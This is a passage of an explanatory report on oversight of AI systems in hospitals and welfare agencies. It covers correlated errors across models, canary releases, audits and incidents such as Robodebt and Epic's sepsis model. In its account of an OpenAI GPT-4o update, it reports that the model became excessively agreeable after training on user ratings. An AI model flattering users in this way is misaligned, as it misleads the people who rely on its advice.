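A hospital can still write rules for part of the problem. In the earlier triage example, the hospital group might decide that the model can never send anyone with chest pain, breathing trouble or a high fever to the back of the queue. Suppose this prevents 600 of the 1,000 daily mistakes but also gives urgent appointments to 20,000 people who don't need them. That is about 33 unnecessary appointments for each mistake prevented. The group might accept that ratio for chest pain but not for fever.

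A rule good enough to catch all 1,000 mistakes would amount to a second triage system. The hospital's protection would then depend on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

In benefits decisions, software can check a claimant's age or recorded income against the law and block an award that breaks the rules, but it cannot check in the same way whether someone is too ill to work. Advice is even harder to limit, because a phone bot that confuses retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, as happened in AARP's test calls, doesn't exceed any permission or cap. The agency could stop the bot from discussing the subject, but then a person would have to answer those calls.

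Limits on actions also do not protect against a model that fails to act. The water-dosing system can deal with this because it measures the water and switches to the backup if the model lets the chlorine run low. An agency that only caps the number of cases its agent alters would not notice claims that the agent ignored. It could instead send any claim that has waited 30 days to a member of staff.

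A sensible limit can be wrong in an emergency. If sewage leaks into the river, the waterworks may need more chlorine than its envelope normally allows. Sharma and Pursiainen would leave such decisions to people, who set the goals and limits within which the AI system works. The F-16 system gives pilots some of this control, letting them choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying or turn the system off. A waterworks could likewise let two senior engineers together raise the maximum dose for a few hours, using controls that the model cannot reach. Their judgement under pressure would depend on how much they had practised without the model.

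## Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model protects people only from mistakes it doesn't share with the first. Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The extra versions are worth writing only if they rarely fail on the same input.

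### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program, which had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Nine students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The students agreed not to discuss their work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them.

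Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million more random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and an Irvine program failed on all of those cases. By chance, the two would have been expected to share less than one failure.

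About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can give wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Both mistakes arose because the students found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because of the specification.

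### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the result. They thought that the students who wrote the programs had followed a casual process, that the 200 tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs in six languages. Only one pair of the 82 faults that the programmers removed before acceptance was identical.

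In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' earlier experiments. They also said that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. The results reported for the six-program experiment did not include how often the programs failed together.

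Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which the NASA researchers described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. In their reply, Knight and Leveson wrote that the NASA group, which included Kelly, had also concluded that the programs' failures were not independent.

Voting did help in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's, the average program failed on 7 of every 10,000 cases and the average group of three failed on 0.4, about 17 times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Knight and Leveson objected only to relying on the method for extremely high reliability. The argument continued for years, and Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the question of correlated faults debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability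 Features of N-Version Programming*.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Joseph argued that a vote gives a wrong result only when several versions produce similar errors. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most versions were wrong, even if their outputs differed, because a system that gives no answer hasn't done its job. Their rule suits a missile interceptor, but in a triage service a nurse can take over when two models disagree, so two different wrong answers are much less dangerous than two identical ones.

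### Why separate work isn't enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Over all the inputs that the service receives, the probability is E[θ²], where E means the average. As with two random samples from one model, this equals the square of the average plus the variance:

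P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If failures were independent, both models in a pair would fail with probability E[θ]². Because the variance of θ is never negative, the average pair fails together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose no model errs on 80% of cases, and half of all models err on each of the others. The average model is then wrong on 10% of cases. If errors were independent, two randomly chosen models would both be wrong on 1% of cases. They are both wrong on 5%, because the variance across cases in the share of models that err adds 4 percentage points.

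If each answer is yes or no, a majority vote among three of these models leaves the overall error rate at 10%, because on the hard cases the majority is wrong half the time, just like a single model. If the models' errors were independent, voting would reduce the rate to 2.8%. If 60% of models failed on the hard cases, voting would raise the error rate from 12% for one model to about 13%.

Low error rates don't solve the problem, because the formula depends on how unevenly errors are spread across inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the designer wants the programs' combined vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if their failures were independent, but 17 are needed because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the distribution of difficulty in this example because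 little data existed.

Their formula also describes the average pair. A particular pair may do much better or worse, and the Virginia program and its partner in Irvine did worse.

### Choosing methods that fail on different cases

An operator can try to beat the average by choosing two methods that find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case and showed that diverse methods lower the probability of failing together. If the two methods have difficulties θ₁ and θ₂, the formula becomes

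P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The earlier example paired a language model that reads a patient's description with a formula based on heart rate and temperature. Suppose 20% of cases are hard for each method, and each is wrong on half of its own hard cases and on no others.

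| Cases that are hard for the formula | Both methods wrong |
|---|---|
| The same 20% as for the language model | 5% |
| An unrelated 20%, so that 4% of cases are hard for both | 1% |
| A 20% with no overlap | 0% |

Real methods will rarely reach the bottom row. A patient who has normal readings and leaves out an important symptom is hard for both.

Industry's experience with diverse software is encouraging but limited. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found no reports of catastrophic failures from software design faults in safety-critical systems that used diverse versions. The versions had sometimes disagreed, which may mean that one of them caught a mistake, but a temporary hardware fault can also cause a disagreement. Littlewood and colleagues could not tell whether spending the same money on a single program would have achieved more.

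Keeping teams apart can also cause mistakes. Boeing decided against using separately written versions of the software for its 777, partly because the separation would have limited discussion between its software and system engineers. Those discussions help catch errors in the requirements, which would otherwise affect every version.

Identical copies sometimes avoid failing together from a shared fault if their inputs differ. Littlewood and colleagues cite Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. This arrangement survived 82% of software failures, because many depended on the exact state of one machine. In another experiment, researchers retried failed inputs with small changes. The chance of failing again ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault.

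An operator could also reword a question and put it to the same model again. This may expose an answer that depends on the wording, but it is unlikely to help if the model has learned the wrong dose of a drug.

### How often language models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues made one of the largest comparisons of errors across language models. Two of their datasets came from public leaderboards that score models on multiple-choice questions, one run by Stanford University (HELM) and one by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

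| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures assume a model picks at random among the wrong options. HELM's questions have three wrong options each, while most on the Hugging Face leaderboard have nine. Agreement was above chance for every pair on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

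For the third dataset, 20 models each gave 1,800 ratings of how well a résumé fitted a job description. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the same pairs of résumés and job descriptions, and measured how far each model's ratings differed from theirs. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This evidence is weaker because suitability for a job is partly a matter of opinion, so the models may have agreed on a reasonable view that the researchers didn't share.

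On the leaderboards, models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even if they came from different companies. On HELM, the regression implies that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 60% for two average models.

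A faulty answer key could explain part of this pattern. If the key is wrong, two good models that both give the correct answer count as making the same mistake. Good models may also make most of their remaining mistakes on questions with one especially plausible wrong option.

Models from different suppliers can make many of the same mistakes. On the HELM benchmark, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

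These shared errors also make a model less reliable at checking another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, this inflated the scores of less accurate models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the marking model had made the same mistake. The inflation was often larger for models from the marking model's own company.

They also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. With 20 employers ranking applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% reflects both good judgement and shared mistakes.

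### From agreement to undetected mistakes

The 60% figure from HELM is easy to misread. It describes how often two models agree once both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong in the first place. An operator who compares two models needs both numbers:

undetected shared errors = P(both wrong) × P(same answer, given both wrong).

Suppose two models answer questions with one right and three wrong options, and each is wrong on 10% of them. If they err independently and choose among the wrong options at random, both are wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on a third of those, or about 0.33% of all questions. If both are wrong on 5%, as in the earlier example of uneven difficulty, and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, comparing their answers would miss the errors on 3% of all questions.

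| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
| Only one wrong | 18% | 10% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0.67% | 2% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0.33% | 3% |

Undetected errors are nine times as common in the right-hand column. Most of the increase comes from the joint error rate, which is five times as high. When both models are wrong, they are also 1.8 times as likely to choose the same wrong answer. The agreement rates that Kim and colleagues report measure only this second, smaller factor, so an operator cannot use them as a value of β, the fraction of errors that two models share.

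The second model is still useful. One model alone would make undetected errors on 10% of questions, while the pair would make them on 3% if staff review the 12% on which the models disagree and settle them correctly. Independent models would disagree on almost 19%, so shared errors leave staff with fewer questions to review. A low rate of disagreement therefore does not prove that both models are right.

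If a triage model can answer only "urgent" or "routine", two models that are both wrong about a patient must give the same answer, so the undetected share is the full joint error rate of 5%. Asking the models for a more detailed answer, such as the suspected condition, may reveal some of those mistakes, because two models can reach the wrong category for different reasons.

### Shared training or hard questions?

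Kim and colleagues compared the similarity between models' results with a simple estimate of what chance would produce. Jo, Garg (who also worked on that study) and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that this choice of baseline can determine the result. For example, two unrelated students who both get the easy exam questions right and the hard ones wrong will have similar results without any copying.

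To allow for this, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method for scoring exams that estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. They predicted how each model should do on each question, subtracted the prediction from the actual result and looked for any remaining correlation.

On HELM, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. It also shrank on the Hugging Face data, but the models there still formed two groups, which seemed to reflect who had built them and how, rather than the subjects they were good at.

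This method has its own weakness, because it estimates how hard each question is from the models' mistakes. If every model has the same blind spot, the method treats the questions they all get wrong as hard and finds no unusual agreement. Jo and colleagues found almost no correlation when they analysed only OpenAI's models, but it appeared as they added other companies' models, whose different mistakes gave a better estimate of difficulty. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. HELM might therefore contain little monoculture, or so much that the method cannot detect it.

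An operator can count the people at risk without settling this dispute. If two models wrongly send the same patient home, the patient is harmed whether the cause is shared training or a hard case. In Eckhardt and Lee's account, separate programs fail together because some cases are harder than others, so correcting for difficulty removes part of what the operator needs to measure.

What the operator should do next depends on why the models make the same mistake. If patients' messages leave out a vital fact, every model that reads only those messages will struggle, and the service should ask patients another question. If the models all learned from the same outdated guideline, a model trained on different data might do better.

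### Forecasts and missing data

The same problem of baselines arises in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of forecasts. Spiro asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of events in 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

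If the models' errors vary by similar amounts, averaging three forecasts with that correlation reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. But Spiro's measure can exaggerate how alike the models are, because it subtracts the same outcome from every forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular belief. Spiro points out that human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research.

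Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared, human forecasts moved slightly towards the models' later answers, but no clear effect remained after accounting for both moving towards the truth. The test was too small to detect a modest influence, and Metaculus attracts unusually careful forecasters. Staff who see a model's answer before giving their own may be easier to sway.

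Models from separate companies might also share blind spots. Cohen and colleagues showed that they can all fail a small group that is missing from their shared data. If a group makes up 1 in 1,000 people, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A sample of 7,000 records reduces the chance to about 1 in 1,000.

In this situation, the number of models matters less than the amount and variety of data. The proof concerns simple classifiers that sort cases into two categories, and Cohen and colleagues don't measure how far it applies to language models. A commercial model's training data, which covers much of the internet, probably includes something about any large group of patients, but it may include very little about people with a rare disease who speak a minority language.

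### Newer models and AI-written programs

Companies have since replaced the models in these measurements. Spiro's three were already old by 2026, and Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. If agreement has kept rising with accuracy, today's best models choose the same wrong answer more often than those in the table. But they also make fewer mistakes, so undetected errors may still have fallen. For instance, two models that are both wrong on 1.5% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 80% of those make undetected errors on 1.2%, compared with 3% in the earlier example.

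Language models have also made N-version programming much cheaper. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with generating many versions of a program from one specification. How often such versions fail together is an open question. A single model might repeat one misunderstanding in every version, much as the students did. Using several models would help only to the extent that their misunderstandings differ.

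### Measuring a pair of models

Multiple-choice exams are a poor substitute for a hospital's own cases, so an operator has to test the pair of models it intends to use on those cases. Proving that shared errors are rare takes a lot of data. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 cases without a failure, and a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000. Someone also has to know the right answer in each case. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need, experiments cannot justify assuming that software versions fail independently.

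The share of mistakes that two models have in common is easier to estimate. The hospital could collect 200 known mistakes by its first model and give the same cases to the second. If the second model got 60 of them wrong, β would be about 0.3, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The true figure could well be higher, because the hospital can test only the mistakes that somebody noticed. If staff already use the second model to check the first, they are most likely to have missed the mistakes that both models make.

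## How soon is a model's failure noticed?

An operator can stop a fault only after somebody recognises it, and a 1% canary release produces few mistakes for staff to find. How long the operator should wait before expanding the release depends on how often the fault does harm and how often someone traces that harm to the model.

### How long the first sign takes

Let p be the fraction of contacts that end in harm, as before, and let r be the fraction of harmed cases that someone recognises as the model's mistake. Each contact then has a probability p × r of producing a recognised case. The probability that n contacts produce none is

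(1 − p × r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−p × r × n).

This falls to 5% when p × r × n is about 3. The operator therefore has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case after

n ≈ 3 ÷ (p × r) contacts.

In the triage example, p is 0.001. Suppose r is 0.1, because most patients never connect what happened to them with the advice they got. The operator then needs 30,000 contacts. A 1% canary handles 10,000 a day, so it reaches that number in three days.

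If the fault harms only 1 contact in 100,000, the same canary needs 3 million contacts, which takes 300 days. Few operators would wait that long, so a fault this rare will probably reach everyone before anyone notices it.

A smaller canary delays the first recognised case but doesn't change how many people the fault harms before then. On average, the first recognised case is number 1/r among the people harmed. When r is 0.1, that is the tenth person, whether the fault takes 15 minutes to harm ten people in a full release or a day in a 1% canary. The table also includes the people harmed afterwards if staff need two days to investigate and withdraw the new version.

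| Release | Time for a 95% chance of one recognised case | Average number harmed by the first recognised case | Harmed during a two-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 43 minutes | 10 | 2,000 |
| One of 20 equal cells | 14 hours | 10 | 100 |
| 1% canary | 3 days | 10 | 20 |

Almost all of the canary's benefit appears in the last column. Better recognition helps in the third column, where raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the average from 10 to 2. In a full release, that reduction hardly matters unless staff also respond faster.

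A small canary also helps when harm takes time to show. If a wrongly downgraded patient returns only after a week, the fault continues for another seven days and harms 7,000 more people in a full release, compared with 70 more in the canary.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that one recognised case is enough to raise the alarm. Suppose the old version already wrongly downgraded 1 contact in 2,000. The canary produces one recognised case a day, compared with one every two days under the old version. Telling those rates apart takes about a month if the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the fault. By then the new version has harmed about 300 people, half of whom the old version would also have harmed.

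Operators seldom know r, but they can estimate it. Staff could closely review 10,000 randomly chosen past contacts, find perhaps ten harmful mistakes, and check how many had already been reported. Ten mistakes would give only a rough estimate, but it would probably be better than a guess.

### How long real faults lasted

In the five cases below, people took from days to years to notice the failure. Claude, GPT-4o and the Epic sepsis model are learned models, while Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, and the American system for survivors' benefits followed fixed rules. These last two are still useful comparisons because a wrong decision made by a rule is about as hard for the person receiving it to recognise as one made by a model.

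| System | Start | Reach | Delay | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | About three weeks to an investigation, 30 days to a fix | Users' complaints |
| GPT-4o, overly agreeable update | 24 April 2025 | All users of the updated model within a day | Three days to recognition | Users' feedback and OpenAI's monitoring |
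| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | 2018 | Hundreds of US hospitals | About three years to a large published test | Researchers compared its scores with patients' outcomes |
| Robodebt | 2015 | 433,000 people | More than a year to widespread criticism, more than four to its end | Complaints, then legal advice |
| US survivors' benefits | Errors from September 2023 or earlier | 98% of letters in an audit of about 8,100 decisions | Up to 31 months to a public report | An inspector general's audit |

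### Claude and ChatGPT

Users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025, soon after the routing fault appeared. Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and investigated only when the reports became more frequent and persistent. The other two faults lasted about one to three weeks. One of them took eight days to reverse, even though it occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

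Claude has millions of users, so Anthropic had plenty of traffic in which to find the faults. The routing fault initially affected only 0.8% of requests. Even at that rate, if 1 in 1,000 degraded answers had led someone to recognise the fault, 375,000 requests would have been enough for a 95% chance of finding it. The difficulty was that too few degraded answers led to recognition. Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so Anthropic's tests missed the decline. With one of the faults, the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

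Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same exchange were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine change sent more traffic to the wrong servers, but staff did not immediately connect the complaints to the change.

Much the same happened in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes, including the instruction to be brief. On 4 March, the company reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default to make it faster, then reversed the change on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude Code keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour.

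That bug lasted 15 days. It had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. Anthropic credits the users who sent specific, reproducible examples. By the time Anthropic published its explanation, several users had said they had cancelled their subscriptions (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI recognised its fault much sooner, within three days of starting to release the GPT-4o update, but by then the update had reached everyone. The tests OpenAI required before a release did not include one for excessive agreement. Its trial on a small group of users relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the company had also begun using those ratings to train the model. Because the ratings had helped cause the fault, they were a poor way to detect it. In the triage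 service, a patient who hopes to avoid hospital may give a high rating to wrong advice that the symptoms can wait.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

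Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about which cases to count as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically useful. A hospital that checked the model against the same codes might have seen nothing wrong.

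A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and the sepsis model can use those orders as data. When researchers gave the model only data from before any test or treatment, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A model can therefore look accurate in a hospital's records while adding little to what doctors already suspect.

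More than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the study that reported its fault. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version, released in 2022, at four health systems and found it better than the first at all of them. The second version also needs local checks, because to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

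### Robodebt and other benefits decisions

Robodebt compared the income people reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records, divided by 26. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits. The scheme would assign them A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year and treat their 13 reports of no income as false. Anyone who could not disprove the figure received a demand for repayment.

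Some officials had doubts before the scheme began. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. By the end of 2016 the scheme was facing public criticism, and a sharp rise in complaints led the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, to investigate. But the Ombudsman's April 2017 report did not find averaging unlawful, and the government used the report to defend the scheme, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). The Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Robodebt did not stop until late 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the method broke the law.

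Complaints gave the operator plenty of warning in this case, so most of the four years counts as response time. Technical monitoring cannot shorten the delay if managers ignore or conceal its results. The government wrongly claimed A$1.7 billion from 433,000 people, according to China Daily's (2025) report on the later royal commission. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

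An alarm on the error rate might not have gone off. Gizmodo Australia reports that the automated system's 20% discrepancy rate, a rough measure of how often it wrongly suspected a debt, matched that of the earlier manual process. Staff had carried out about 20,000 reviews a year by hand, and automation greatly increased the number of reviews. In the counting formula, p stayed the same while V rose, so an operator should track the number of people harmed as well as the error rate.

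The agency also struggled to find the people it had harmed. InnovationAus' *ServicesAus’ tech systems made robodebt worse* reports that the agency had not recorded which debts relied on averaging, so staff had to check them by hand, and that it kept collecting some of them after admitting the problem. New Zealand's social development ministry had a similar difficulty in 2026, when processing delays led it to wrongly suspend benefits. Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* reports that the ministry could not say how many people had lost payments, because the information was in individual files. An AI service can avoid this by storing the model version, prompt and source data with every decision.

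Since 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs has used software to decide some claims from the families of dead veterans. The software reads documents such as death certificates and applies coded rules. *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that an inspector general found the software wrongly approved at least $2.7 million between September 2023 and August 2024. One family received $22,692 after the software treated pulmonary hypertension as ordinary hypertension, a different condition.

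Families who receive too much money have little reason to complain, so r was probably close to zero for those errors. The letters were easier to check. WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) reports that 98% of the letters left out legally required findings or failed to summarise the evidence properly, so a reviewer who compared a single letter with the legal requirements would have had a 98% chance of finding the fault.

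Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit for families whose travel records suggested that they had emigrated. Staff no longer compared those records with payroll data, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact*, which covers a 2026 National Audit Office report. Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki. Ciemna strona brytyjskich świadczeń*, relaying figures from the Guardian, puts the wrongful stoppages at 17,048 out of 23,794, with more than 5,500 cases unresolved. A parent with a current British payslip has probably not emigrated, so the payroll check could have flagged many of these cases before anyone lost money.

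### Test cases with known answers

An operator can add invented patients to live traffic and have software check the model's answers against the correct ones. The software recognises every mistake on these cases, so r is effectively 1. If the fault affects 1 in 1,000 patients, invented or real, 3,000 test cases give a 95% chance of exposing it without harming anyone. At 1,000 test cases a day, this takes three days regardless of the canary's size.

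Testing the live system matters because a separate copy may lack the fault. Anthropic's routing error, for instance, depended on how the company directed real traffic. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems and added an automatic check for unexpected characters in the output.

Tests find only the kinds of mistake that their writers thought to check for. Anthropic spent several weeks testing its instruction to be brief and saw no decline, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. Detecting a small decline also takes many cases. To reliably distinguish a version that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 77% of the time, each needs about 4,000 cases if the two versions receive different ones. When a test uses an invented patient, staff must also make sure that the patient doesn't take a real appointment or end up in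 the medical records.

### Random human audits

Audits can find mistakes that no test was designed to catch and no patient reported. Suppose nurses review random contacts, taking five minutes each, and recognise 80% of the wrongful downgrades they see. They would need about 3,750 reviews, or 39 eight-hour shifts, for a 95% chance of finding a wrongful downgrade.

The hospital can reduce the number of reviews by checking only the patients the model sends to the back of the queue, since every wrongful downgrade is among them. If they are 20% of all patients, 750 reviews are enough, which takes about eight shifts. For a fault that harms 1 contact in 100,000, this method still takes 75,000 reviews.

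A nurse who reviews the model's answers may make the same mistake as the model if both read the same incomplete message. To catch these mistakes, the hospital can call some patients and ask about symptoms they left out. It can also hide the model's answer until the nurse has made a decision.

An audit also has to include cases the model did not select. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that chooses which benefit claims staff should review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Staff still make the decisions, but if they reviewed only the claims the model chose, they would not learn which errors it missed. Reviewing a random sample of the other claims would reveal such errors. It would also help staff test whether the model singles out particular groups, as researchers say the department's earlier tools did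 with older, disabled and non-UK claimants.

### Outcomes by group

Hospitals can compare the model's decisions with later outcomes, such as emergency admissions or deaths. Breaking the results down by patient group can reveal a fault much sooner. In the earlier example, the model wrongly downgrades only people who describe their symptoms in a second language. Suppose 5% of patients normally come back within a week, and every patient the model wrongly downgrades comes back too.

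| Patients in the 1% canary | Contacts a day | Normal return rate | Return rate with the fault | Contacts needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 5% | 5.1% | About seven weeks' worth |
| Second-language speakers | 200 | 5% | 10% | Less than two days' worth |

These figures again allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the fault. In both rows, detection also takes an extra week for the patients to return.

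Checking more groups produces more false alarms. If the hospital checks 20 groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, it has a 64% chance of at least one. It can set a stricter limit for each group, but it will then take longer to detect real faults. The hospital must also know which groups to check and have the data to identify them.

Outcome data can be misleading too, as the Epic model's records were. If a doctor notices a wrongful downgrade and sees the patient anyway, and the patient does well, the outcome data won't show the model's mistake. The hospital can recover some of this information by recording each time staff overrule the model.

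### Complaints and appeals

People can report harms that nobody thought to measure, but only if they know about the mistake and can reach someone who will act on it. Robodebt's early letters left out the scheme's helpline number. People called general lines instead, waited a long time and often reached staff who did not understand the system, according to The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017). People who are ill, busy or afraid of the agency may not complain at all, so the reporting rate r can be lowest among those whom a mistake hurts most.

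A complaint is much more useful if software attaches the model version to it. Staff can then compare complaints per 1,000 contacts between users on the canary version and everyone else. This comparison would have made it easier for Anthropic to connect its users' reports to particular changes.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems to managers, and a system to alert senior officials to important tribunal cases. A tribunal ruling is stronger evidence than an ordinary complaint, because someone independent has examined the decision, but it usually arrives much later. The commission also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions, so that oversight would not rely entirely on people who had already been harmed.

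### A group served without the model

A canary release can miss a flaw that the old and new versions share. To find such a flaw, a hospital can send a random 1% of patients to nurses who don't use the model and compare the results. This comparison can also reveal drift.

In the triage service, a 1% comparison group would be 10,000 contacts a day. At five minutes each, these would occupy about 104 nurses on eight-hour shifts. Even with a group this large, if 5% of patients normally return within a week, it would take about seven weeks to show that the model was harming 1 more patient in every 1,000 than the nurses did. A hospital could afford a smaller group, but it would then detect only larger differences. The comparison also raises an ethical problem, because if the model is better than the nurses, patients in the comparison group get worse care.

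Researchers can compare two models without withholding alerts from anyone if one model runs silently. When the four health systems switched to Epic's second sepsis model, the software kept calculating the first model's scores without showing them to staff, so researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. But the silent scores had no effect on treatment, so researchers could not use them to determine whether patients would have fared better with the first model's alerts or with none.

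## Do the boundaries between groups hold?

A cell protects other users only if a failure stays inside it. Large cloud outages are the best tests of this so far, because cloud companies divide their systems carefully and often explain publicly what went wrong. Faults in ordinary software, not AI, caused the outages at Microsoft in 2020 and 2026 and at CrowdStrike in 2024, but AI services run on the same kinds of servers, networks and sign-in systems.

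These outages, like the AI developers' reports on releases that went wrong, are a biased sample, so they can show how boundaries break but not how often.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

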